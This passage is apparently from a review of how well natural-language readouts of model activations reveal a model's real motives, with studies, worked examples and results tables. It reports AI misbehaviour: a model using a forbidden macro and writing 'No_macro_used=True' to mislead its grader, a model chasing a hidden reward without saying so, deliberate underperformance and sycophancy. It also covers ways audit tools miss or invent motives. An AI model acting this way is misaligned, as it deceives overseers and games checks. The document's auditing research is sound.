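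On the set with 32 claims, the readouts were much better at predicting whether the answer had changed, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92. Sood attributes this to an easier test, because many of the questions share their wording even when the classifier hasn't seen the claim itself, and because the pressure changed the answer in 47% of trials. In one survey run, with the Qwen model under the pressure of most people's choice, the question's text predicted a change better than the readout did (0.614 against 0.577). In the other five runs where Sood made this comparison, the readout did better than the question's text by 0.105 to 0.180.

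#### Adding the missing sentence

Sood then tested whether an NLA's training would reward a verbaliser for stating that the pressure had worked. Sood took 200 readouts per model and added a true sentence about whether the user's opinion had moved the model, the corresponding false sentence, or an unrelated sentence of similar length. The reconstructor then rebuilt the activation from each version. If the information helped, the true sentence should have given the best reconstruction. But it did no better than the false one, and both gave worse reconstructions than the unrelated sentence.

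The readouts in this test came from the easier set, where they already predicted quite well whether the answer had changed, so a true sentence may have had little to add. That doesn't explain why the false sentence did no more harm than the true one. A more serious objection is that the reconstructor's training data probably contained no such sentences. A verbaliser and reconstructor trained together on conversations full of social pressure might learn to use them. Sood's claim that no verbaliser should be able to recover the information under this training objective is therefore too strong, although the result does show that these two reconstructors gave their verbalisers no training incentive to report it.

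#### A judge that missed a planted word

Researchers usually have a language model grade readouts, and Sood intended to do the same. Sood gave the judge pairs of readouts from trials with the same answer and asked it to pick the one from the trial where the pressure had changed the answer. The judge did well when Sood added a sentence that named the influence, but much worse with less help. Sood then planted a unique word in every readout from a trial with a changed answer and in none of the others. Picking the readout with that word each time would have scored 100%, and guessing would have scored 50%. The judge scored 43.0% on the Qwen readouts and 70.5% on the Gemma readouts. Sood used the word classifier for the main results instead.

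A judge's failure to find anything in a set of readouts is therefore weak evidence that they contain nothing. The evidence is stronger when the judge only has to find an explicit statement, which Sood's judge could do.

The audit is self-published and covers two small NLAs, because the released ones for models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did not fit on Sood's hardware. It also reads a single token per trial. Two larger studies that used different methods had results consistent with the audit's.

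### Predicting what an edit would change

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether readouts reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct option, followed by one question with the square next to a wrong option. They kept only cases where Qwen answered this last question wrong. The test set has 438 pairs of cases, matched on difficulty. In each pair, removing the hint led Qwen to answer correctly in one case and left its wrong answer unchanged in the other. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the NLA's description of the activation at the last square and estimated the probability that the hint had mattered. Unlike Sood's judge, this one also received 48 other readouts with the correct labels.

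Longer training and new NLA designs barely changed the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had better results with a similar test, but they asked whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked what the model would have done with different text. Their choice of token may also have made the test harder. The model may not have processed all the options by the last square, so the hint and the right answer might still have been competing to determine the output.

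In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes that nobody had planted. They sampled 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged unexpected behaviour and investigated it by editing the prompt, sampling again and measuring how often the behaviour occurred.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number by the first value and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a range of 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the two values "a" and "b". About 17% of responses were wrong when only "max" was renamed, and about 7% when only "min" was renamed. Most of the errors therefore depend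 on both names being present. A readout that mentioned both names would still leave out how they combine to cause the errors.

The main experiment tested whether tools for reading activations help predict the result of such an edit. Claude Opus 4.8 received a conversation, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. In some conditions it could also call a tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, an NLA and a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The NLA and the sparse autoencoder could read up to 32 tokens per call. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. The table gives AUROCs for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts.

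| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, and when the number of calls or the number of tokens per call was raised or lowered. On short conversations, giving the predictor the readout for every token didn't help either, so a poor choice of tokens doesn't explain the result.

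Karvonen and colleagues took 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour and had a judge look for any readout stating that the edited feature caused the behaviour. The judge found one for only 3 edits (0.6%). Checking every token of the conversation, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised the share to 1.2%. Sood's result gives less reason to distrust this count than it would a count of subtler signals, because the judge was looking for explicit statements.

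Weaker clues were more common. At least one readout supported the proposed cause for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and for 30% of those that did not. But most of these clues repeated what the conversation already showed. Adding them to a prediction based on the conversation raised the AUROC by 0.001.

Readouts can also describe a plausible motive that didn't cause the output. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a well-known streamer's channel. The prompt contained "xqc" as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and Gemma stopped choosing it when the investigator changed the default. Without the readouts, the predictor noticed the default and got the answer right. With them, it concluded that Gemma had picked the streamer for his fame, because the NLA readouts from the point where Gemma looked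 up the channel often described listing famous streamers.

With readouts, the predictor more often concluded that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy with the NLA fell from 73% to 63% for edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% for edits that did not. If a predictor treats readouts as naming the cause, it may take a factor's absence from the readout as evidence that the factor was not the cause.

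#### What the null result covers

The experiment tests dominant motives more than secondary ones. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the behaviour's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the shift was 15 points or less. They discarded everything in between, which would have included all three invented cases of agreement with the user, where removing his opinion lowers the probability by 17, 19 and 30 points. If readouts don't help to identify causes that shift the frequency by 50 points, they are unlikely to do better with smaller ones, though nobody has measured that.

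Many of the behaviours were also simple errors or odd choices. The same kinds of tools had helped auditors with models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk, where a concept absent from the prompt stands out in the readout. In an ordinary conversation, the cause is usually something in the prompt, and it appears in the readout alongside everything else from the prompt.

In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what this means for Anthropic's own audits. The claims in these audits are usually about what a model believed, for example that it considered a way around its permissions legitimate. Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it believed otherwise, and the readout doesn't test that. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive at most. Representations can also change after the model has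 acted, and a readout that identifies a past deception is weaker evidence that the model intended to deceive.

### Missing from the activation or from the readout

The researchers disagree about where information about a motive's effect is lost. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little of this information, and cite the null result of Karvonen and colleagues as support. Sood thinks, based on the probes, that the activations contain it but that training doesn't reward reporting it. Karvonen and colleagues leave the question open, and add that the relationship between cause and behaviour may lie in the model's weights.

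The earlier formula for the push towards an answer, $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$, shows why the weights could matter. If the model agrees because $s$ is positive, removing consideration $j$ reverses the answer only if

$$w_j x_j > s.$$

A perfect readout would give the size $x_j$ of every consideration in the activation, but the activation doesn't contain the weights $w_j$, which determine how strongly the later layers respond to each one. A reader therefore couldn't work out from the readout alone which considerations decided the answer.

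At a late layer, though, the model may already have added up most of the pushes, and the activation may contain something close to their total, $s$. The user's opinion adds 0.8 in both of the first two invented cases, but it reverses the answer only when the total is 0.3, not when it is 1.3. A probe that detected how close the decision was would therefore predict fairly well whether an opinion had changed the answer, without detecting the opinion's effect.

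This explanation fits the published results better than either simple view. The activation probably contains the considerations and some measure of how close the decision was, and a probe can combine these into a fairly accurate prediction. But it may contain no separate record that the user changed the answer, in which case the verbaliser had no such record to report. To test this directly, researchers could train a verbaliser on cases where they know whether the answer changed. If it then predicted changes in new conversations better than a strong model that reads only the text, the activations must have held information that the text did not. Sood proposes adding a reward of this kind to NLA training, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest training existing tools on their data.

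### Editing a readout and running the model again

Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictors change any activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. An auditor is free to do so, and an NLA offers a convenient way. Let $z$ be the original readout and $z'$ a copy in which the auditor has changed one claim. The reconstructor $R$ turns both into activations, and the difference

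$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z)$$

is a direction that corresponds to the edit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add it to the model's own activation $h$ with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels much of the reconstructor's error, since both contain it. This probably helps explain why the method changed the carrot rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6 when replacing the whole activation did not. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the readout at the line break. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Claude stopped ending the next line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange, including one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

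The edited readout contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made Claude more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem and comes closer to testing a motive. It uses the prompt in which the user asks for an odd number but a formula in the system prompt rewards even ones. Claude always gave an odd number without the formula. With it, Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in readouts from the end of the formula and added the resulting direction at that one token. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and it still always answered with a number. This is good evidence that Claude's representation of the reward influenced its choice, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers or any particular answer.

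Small changes to the prompt, the size of the reward and even numerical rounding affect whether Claude picks an even number. The researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface. The comparison with the random vector still holds, but the reward changed Claude's choice only under particular conditions.

*VERS* (2026) applies the same technique to models that reason at length, with a larger sample of 200 correct pieces of reasoning. It edits readouts at the breaks between paragraphs. Before ordinary paragraphs, an edit expressing doubt raised the share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it to 6.5%. Before paragraphs that began with "Wait", an edit towards continuing lowered the share from 96.5% to 74.2%, compared with 94.1% for a random vector. These effects follow the meaning of the edit,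 but the edits were added at low strength because stronger additions suppressed doubt whatever the edit said.

#### Reversing a motive is not removing it

Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a readout reverses a consideration instead of removing it. In the first invented case, removing the user's opinion lowers the probability of agreement from 79% to 62%, so the model still agrees. Reversing the opinion, so that it subtracts 0.8 instead of adding it, lowers the total to −0.3 and the probability to 43%, so the model changes its answer. An auditor who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that the opinion had decided the original answer. Deleting the phrase about the opinion from the readout would be a better test.

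Another difficulty is that the researcher chooses the strength of the addition, and the formula rescales $\Delta$ to that strength whatever its original length. If the phrase about the user's opinion hardly affects the reconstruction, $\Delta$ is short, but rescaling can make it as long as the direction for a dominant motive. At a strength of 0.5, an addition perpendicular to the original activation makes up 20% of the squared length of the result. A successful edit therefore shows that the model responds to a consideration when it is strong, but not how much that consideration contributed at its natural strength.

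*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes attempts to switch two models to a different task by changing the activation at one layer. Inserting the activation that the model itself produces for the new task had almost no effect, and neither did adding the usual steering vector at the scale of the natural change. Only the much larger vector that researchers normally use changed the answer.

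An auditor could leave $\Delta$ at its original length, but a null result would then mean little. The opinion may also be present at other tokens and layers that the edit doesn't change, and the reconstructor may not have captured it accurately. Removing the user's opinion from the prompt and rerunning the model is usually a simpler way to check for a suspected secondary motive, and the result is easier to interpret. Editing a readout is more useful for a consideration that no single part of the prompt contains, such as a suspicion that the conversation is a test.

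### Tracing which source won

A different approach estimates how much each component of the activations contributed to the output. If a component has size $a_i$ and the output score is $y$, then removing the component changes the score by approximately

$$a_i \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}.$$

Attribution estimates how much a component of an activation affected the output, using the derivative of the output with respect to that component. The derivative takes account of how later layers respond to the component, which a readout of one activation can't do. OpenAI uses attribution to choose among the features of a sparse autoencoder. It previously looked for the features whose activity differed most between a model that misbehaves and one that doesn't, but warns that these features may not cause the misbehaviour. Similarly, a consideration that takes up much of a readout may have had little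 effect on the answer.

An attribution graph extends the calculation to a chain of features leading from the prompt to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic later applied them to the rigged-tool case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 although the tool had returned 492.

The NLA readouts had suggested that Claude worked out 491 while reading the problem and later used that result instead of the tool's. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both affected the final answer, but the feature for 91 had the larger effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as support for that explanation. Unlike the readouts, the graph shows two competing considerations and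 estimates the strength of each. The tool's result is a secondary consideration here, which pushed towards an answer Claude did not give.

The readouts may have contributed little to this explanation. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour, without its cause, to two Claude models that Anthropic had trained before the NLA work appeared. Both gave the correct explanation as their first guess in all ten attempts. The researchers already knew the cause when they wrote the description, which could have affected their wording, but the explanation that a model trusts its own arithmetic is not surprising.

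Attribution can be inaccurate when an output is overdetermined. In the invented case where the plausible claim and the user's opinion each add 2.0, removing the opinion lowers the probability of agreement by 30 points. Attribution estimates a drop of only 14 points, because the derivative at 92% is small. It would be exact in this example if applied to the total $s$ instead of the probability, because $s$ is a simple sum. Neither version is exact in a real model, where one consideration can have a larger effect when another is removed. A graph built from a sparse autoencoder's features also can't show a motive for which the autoencoder has no feature.

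### Training on the results of experiments

If researchers already know from experiments what changes a model's answers, they can train a model to predict the results. Li and colleagues took questions that contained hints, removed the hints, and recorded whether the answers changed. They then trained models to predict whether the answer would change from the question with the hint. They also trained models to predict the effect of changes to activations. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, which they took as a sign of privileged access, meaning that the model could use information about its own workings that an outsider with the same training data did not have.

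Such access would matter a great deal for finding secondary motives, since a model that had it might detect influences that leave no trace in the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested for it with the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on their broader collection of behaviours. For each target model, they trained both models on the same 23,944 examples about the target. The other model predicted the effects of edits as well as the target itself did, whichever model was the target.

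They don't know why their result differs. Privileged access may be fragile, and they note that earlier work on hints with other models found none. On a varied set of behaviours, a model may also need more data to learn its general tendencies before any private information becomes useful. Their experiment doesn't repeat the one by Li and colleagues, so it doesn't refute the finding about hints. But a real audit is more like their varied conversations, where the advantage did not appear, than like a multiple-choice question with a planted hint.

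The training was still useful without privileged access. One of their tests used online posts in which the writer asks whether he was in the wrong, followed by the user's own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in every case that removing the opinion would change its verdict, but this was true in only half of them. Li and colleagues had found that the same model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, so its untrained answers seem to depend mostly on the form of the question. After training on other behaviours, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion changed the verdict and in 9% of those where it did not. Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversations, predicted a change in 67% and 12% of these cases, respectively.

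Karvonen and colleagues got a very different result when they asked for an explanation. They trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to explain its behaviour in its own words, and asked it why it had reached its verdict. It named the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of the cases where it had not. Claude Opus 4.8 named the opinion every time. Of the models tested, only a much larger Qwen model with the same training could tell the cases apart to some extent, naming the opinion in 61% of the cases where it had mattered and 31% of those where it had not. Auditors who want to know whether a motive made a difference should therefore ask about the effect of removing it and, where they can, remove it and check whether the output changes.

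## Whether a reported motive is real

Suppose that the readout for the question about private firms does mention a wish to please the user. An auditor could remove the opinion and rerun the model, but someone with thousands of readouts can't do that for every phrase and has to decide which ones to take seriously. The answer depends on how often the verbaliser mentions such a motive when the model doesn't have it. By Bayes' rule,

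$$\text{odds after a mention} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{mention} \mid \text{motive present})}{P(\text{mention} \mid \text{motive absent})}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in ten has a motive to please the user, and that this motive appears in the readouts of 30% of the models that have it and 5% of those that don't. The ratio of these two rates is 6, so a mention of the motive raises its probability from 10% to 40%. If the verbaliser's output includes flattery in 30% of all conversations about opinions, whether or not the model has the motive, the ratio is 1 and a mention leaves the probability at 10%.

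Measured ratios vary widely. The ratio was at least 4 when models with different secret words read the same prompt, but only about 1.02 for the trained Qwen3-8B, which cited the user's opinion in its explanations almost as often when the opinion hadn't mattered as when it had.

### False claims about the text

Researchers can count invented claims only among those they can check, which in practice are claims about the text the target model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on text resembling web pages. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from each readout, judged whether the text supported them, and rated how specific they were. Haiku sometimes miscategorized claims. The readouts made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat through training while reconstruction improved.

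Claims about themes were true more often than claims about particulars. For a text on Korean historical records, a claim about a theme would be that the text concerns the Joseon dynasty, while a claim about a particular would give the name of a king or an alleged quotation. Most false claims were still related to the text. For instance, one readout contained the false claim that a text about Korean records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's annals.

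A motive given in a readout is probably closer to a particular than to a theme. "Conversation with an opinionated user" is a theme, while "the assistant agrees because the user works in the field" gives one of several reasons that would fit it. If motives follow the same pattern as other particulars, an auditor should trust the wording of a secondary motive less when it is more specific.

#### Repetition

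The finding that repeated claims are more often true comes from running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how many earlier readouts contained each claim in the final readout. Hypothetical rates can illustrate the drawback of relying on repetition, assuming that mentions at different tokens are independent.

| | Chance of a mention in one readout | At least one mention in ten readouts | At least two mentions in ten readouts |
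|---|---|---|---|
| A dominant motive | 60% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| A secondary motive | 10% | 65% | 26% |
| An invented motive | 5% | 40% | 9% |

Requiring a motive to be mentioned at least twice removes most of the invented motives and almost none of the dominant ones. It also removes about 60% of the secondary motives that a single mention would have revealed. The ratio of real secondary motives to invented ones rises from 1.6 to 3.1, but an auditor who applies the rule will mostly find motives that were prominent anyway. It makes more sense to test repeated motives first than to discard those mentioned only once.

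The independence assumption also makes the rule look more reliable than it is. Neighbouring activations are similar, and the same verbaliser reads them all, so a mistake at one token may well recur at the next.

#### Deletion

A reconstructor can in principle help check claims, because a phrase unrelated to the activation shouldn't help rebuild it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. But results on individual texts were too noisy for the reconstructor to be more than a weak check on any one claim.

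#### From the text to the model's reasons

The researchers point out that none of these measurements covers claims about the model's reasons. For example, in one test, Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, had to complete a task without using macros, which are small stored programs. It used one anyway and wrote `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. According to the readouts, the model was thinking about whoever would grade the task and treating this line as a way to mislead them. An auditor can confirm from the script that the model used a macro and wrote the line, but not why it did so.

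Šekrst and Geld propose treating the error rate for checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for claims about the model's processing, because claims about processing are harder to verify. That difficulty makes errors harder to find, but it doesn't make them more common, and Šekrst and Geld concede that nothing guarantees equal rates. The error rate for reported motives could be higher or lower than the rate for checkable claims, and a careful auditor would treat it as unknown.

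### Guesses from the input

Anyone who read the script with the macro would probably suspect the same deception, even without access to the model's activations. A verbaliser might produce its account in a similar way, by recovering the gist of the text from the activation and then guessing what a model in that situation would be trying to do.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalisers need the target's activations. They used six sets of factual questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. One verbaliser used patching, and another was trained with Pan and colleagues' question-answering method. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activation.

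| Average accuracy on six sets of questions | Llama-3-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | 38% | 27% |
| Trained verbaliser | 64% | 61% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The trained verbaliser did score higher than the text alone on some sets. On athletes' sports, for example, the Llama version scored 84% against 76%. Overall, though, a good score on these questions is no evidence that a method reveals anything about the target beyond its input text.

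A verbaliser doesn't have the text, so it could still be reading the answer from the activation. But it could also be recovering the text from the activation and working out the answer itself. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild the text from one layer's activations, then had an ordinary language model answer the questions from the rebuilt text. This method averaged about 64% over the six sets, compared with 61% for the trained verbaliser on the same layer, so recovering the prompt and reasoning about it is enough to explain the verbaliser's performance. In another controlled task, they looked for knowledge that the target model adds to the text as it processes it, and found that the descriptions reflected what the verbaliser knew instead.

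A verbaliser may have learned from its training text that chatbots flatter people. On that basis alone, it could write that the assistant wants to please an opinionated user. It would then write the same about a model that ignored users' opinions.

NLAs may share this weakness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes work by Audrey Anurin, who found that released NLAs largely summarise their input. One model's reconstructor could still use readouts written by another model's verbaliser, although this lost roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. A description that helps rebuild the activations of two different models probably describes, in large part, the text given to both.

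Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a verbaliser is less able to make such guesses than the target model would be if an auditor asked it a follow-up question. The target can reread the whole conversation and combine clues it had not combined when it answered, whereas the verbaliser sees only a single activation. This argument seems good when a guess depends on details. But guessing that the motive is flattery takes little more than the theme of the conversation, and activations convey themes best.

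#### Ruling out a guess

The clearest way to rule out guessing is to keep the text the same while the model's state changes, as in the experiment with secret words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to this when they examined five conversations in which Claude unexpectedly switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The readouts referred to the right language well before Claude used it, and references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian case, references to Russian appeared in the readouts before the prompt mentioned vodka, a word that might have suggested Russian to the verbaliser as easily as to Claude. Claude also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

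These results show that verbalisers can report things that the text doesn't reveal. They don't show whether a reported motive such as pleasing the user is real, because the prompt states the user's opinion and its theme suggests the motive. One could test this by giving the same prompts to two versions of a model, one trained to ignore users' opinions, and comparing how often their readouts mention a wish to please. The two rates would be the numerator and denominator of the ratio.

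### Answers built around the question

An activation oracle has a further source of false motives, since the auditor's question tells it what to talk about. If the activation carries no information about the answer, the training loss is lowest when the oracle falls back on

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}),$$

the frequency of each answer to that kind of question in its training data. Such an oracle will answer fluently whether or not it has read anything in the activation. Unless the training data includes answers like "the activation doesn't show this", it has no reason to produce one.

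Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found invented explanations in tests where a model had deliberately given poor answers. In one case, the conversation was about bypassing electronic locks. When they asked an oracle about it, it replied that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which had nothing to do with why the model had answered poorly. The oracle's narrow training probably made such inventions more common.

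That answer was odd enough to arouse suspicion, but a false answer to a question about a specific motive is harder to notice. If an auditor asks whether the assistant agreed in order to please the user and the oracle answers yes, the auditor supplied every idea in the answer.

Auditors can still use such questions if they measure how often the oracle wrongly answers yes. They could ask the same question about activations from conversations in which the user stated no opinion, and ask about motives that can't apply, such as fear of a threat that nobody made. If the oracle reports flattery in 80% of the control conversations, its report of flattery in the audited conversation is almost no evidence that the motive is real.

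An NLA isn't given a question that could suggest an answer, but its instructions aren't quite neutral. They describe the verbaliser as a researcher "conducting an important investigation", which might make sinister themes a little more likely in all its readouts. A comparison with readouts from ordinary conversations would show this effect too.

### A score that ignores truth

A user of an NLA might hope that a good reconstruction score protects against invented motives. Three experiments suggest that it gives little protection.

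Dingeto tested the readouts by replacing single claims in them with false alternatives. The readouts scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 1.6% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.10, though the test undercounts such cases. Paraphrasing the readouts left the score intact, while masking their content words destroyed it, so the score seems to come from the general sense of the words.

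Most of the specific details in the readouts were probably never in the activations. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the gist. The verbaliser still supplied details in full, confident English, and errors in them did not lower its score.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a related test on a released NLA. For each of 40 conversations, another language model rewrote the readout to make one claim false, such as by changing "trademark" to "copyright", and left the rest unchanged. The reconstructor then turned both versions into activations, and the test checked which was closer to the real activation. The original readout was closer in all 320 comparisons with readouts from other conversations, and in 60.2% of comparisons with versions containing one false claim, where guessing would give 50%. The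 60.2% figure comes from only 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%. The table shows how many degrees various changes add to the reconstruction's error, which is already about 22 degrees for the original readouts.

| Change to the readout | Still true of the conversation? | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping one word mechanically | Not known | 0.05° |
| Making one claim false | No | 0.06° |
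| Paraphrasing lightly | Yes | 1.78° |
| Using the readout from another conversation | Mostly not | 23.86° |

Rewording a true account worsens the reconstruction about thirty times as much as making the account false while keeping almost the same words. The 60.2% is hard to interpret, however, because the experiment assumes that the original readout is true. Since readouts contain many false claims, some comparisons must have been between two false claims, and these would pull the result towards 50% even if the reconstructor were good at telling true claims from false ones.

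#### Starting from implausible claims

In the third experiment, described in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the example descriptions used for the warm start. One set of descriptions led the verbaliser to produce implausible claims. A language model then judged whether the claims in the finished readouts were plausible, given the conversation and general knowledge.

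| | Ordinary start | Implausible start |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two NLAs have almost equal final FVE scores, so comparing those scores would give almost no sign that one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training on reconstruction also lowered the ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims by nearly two-thirds.

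That decline doesn't necessarily contradict the flat rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs, because the two experiments used different models and asked their judges different questions. Judging plausibility also differs from judging truth, since a judge may reject a true claim that is surprising, as hidden motives often are. No one established how reliable the plausibility judge was. The near-tie in FVE is the more reliable result because it doesn't require the judge's percentages to be exact.

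#### False words that the reconstruction needs

A reconstructor can recover activations from implausible claims because it trains alongside the verbaliser and can learn which activations the verbaliser's words accompany, whether or not the words are true. Dingeto observed this in his artificial story and marketplace texts, where he knew the correct value of every slot. In all five runs of ordinary training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed false statements on which the reconstruction depended, which he calls private codes. One code filled a slot whose value the target model had not yet read.

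He detected the codes by using a second reconstructor that had never seen the pair's readouts. With this reconstructor, the share of claims on which the reconstruction depended fell from 53–89% to 8–23% for slots with codes, but held up for true claims. The deletion test would have been misleading here, because deleting a code harms the reconstruction just as deleting a true claim does.

"The assistant wants to please the user" could become a code of this kind, standing for some feature of conversations about opinions. There is no evidence that this has happened in an NLA for a full-sized model. When an outside model reworded the Qwen NLA's readouts, the resulting loss was typically only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's readout, which is evidence against a private vocabulary. But a paraphrase of a false motive states the same false motive, so rewording tests can't detect a code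 that depends on a phrase's meaning rather than its exact words.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld give a more general reason why the score can't show whether a reported motive is real. In one of their examples, a readout describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first description identifies the activation by helping the reconstructor locate it among all possible activations. The second characterises it by stating what it does. If the first is enough to rebuild the activation, the second can be true, false or missing without affecting the score. If the second does raise the score, it does so by moving the reconstruction closer to the target, which a false statement in similar words could also do.

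In the private firms example, "a user with strong views on private firms has asked for agreement" identifies the activation well, while "the assistant agrees in order to please him" characterises it. Auditors want the characterisation, but the score mostly supports the identification.

Šekrst and Geld also find support for this in the deletion test. They argue that if the score measured truth, all false claims should do equally badly, but related false claims contributed more than unrelated ones. I would expect that pattern if the score tracked closeness, but partial truth could also produce it. For example, a readout that names the wrong king from the right dynasty still gets the dynasty right. Their stronger evidence is that the rate of false claims doesn't fall, though it should if training favoured true claims to any useful degree.

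#### The comparison with human self-report

The same problem arises when people explain their own judgments. As Šekrst and Geld recount, Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked for their reasons, people may rely on the context and on general beliefs about how such decisions are made, so their account can be coherent and sincere but wrong.

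In 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, then showed participants the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and those for real choices.

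Rebouillat and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in 2021 with a brain-computer interface and found that self-reports drew on both internal evidence and outside feedback, so the comparison shouldn't be taken to mean that self-reports are pure invention. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. If verbalisers behave similarly, which is only an analogy, they would fill in from the context most often where the activation carries the least information, which is where secondary motives tend to be.

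Ericsson and Simon drew a distinction that may be more useful to auditors. People can often report what they attended to during a task even if they can't explain why they acted as they did, because explaining requires further inference. A readout could likewise be fairly reliable about what the model was representing but much less reliable about what that representation was for. An NLA differs from a person thinking aloud, since a second model writes the account afterwards from a stored activation, but the distinction still applies.

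Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, which can't show what any one person had access to. Auditors have an advantage here because they can put the same language model through the same decision as often as they like with one thing changed, which psychologists can't do with a person.

#### The reply from steering, features and audits

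The best answer to Šekrst and Geld is that readouts have passed tests that don't depend on the reconstruction score. Researchers have edited a readout, steered a model with the result, and changed the model's choices in the direction the edit implied. An auditing agent has used NLAs to uncover an aim that researchers had trained into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared readouts with the features of a sparse autoencoder and generally found strong agreement. A sparse autoencoder applies a much simpler operation to the activation than a language model does, so it has less capacity to make things up. However, its features are usually broader than the claims in a readout. A feature for flattery would be evidence that the topic was present, but not that this particular answer was flattery.

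The most systematic of these tests concern evaluation awareness. Besides using steering, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a formal multiple-choice question about an NMR spectrum became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Mentions of testing in the readouts fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the drops were within noise. The readouts mentioned testing in two of 50 real coding conversations, both about designing evaluations, so the denominator of the ratio is small here.

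Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. They deny that this makes it a belief about being tested, because a representation of artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. They also argue that the steering experiments show that a state affects the output, but not whether it is a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards a certain answer.

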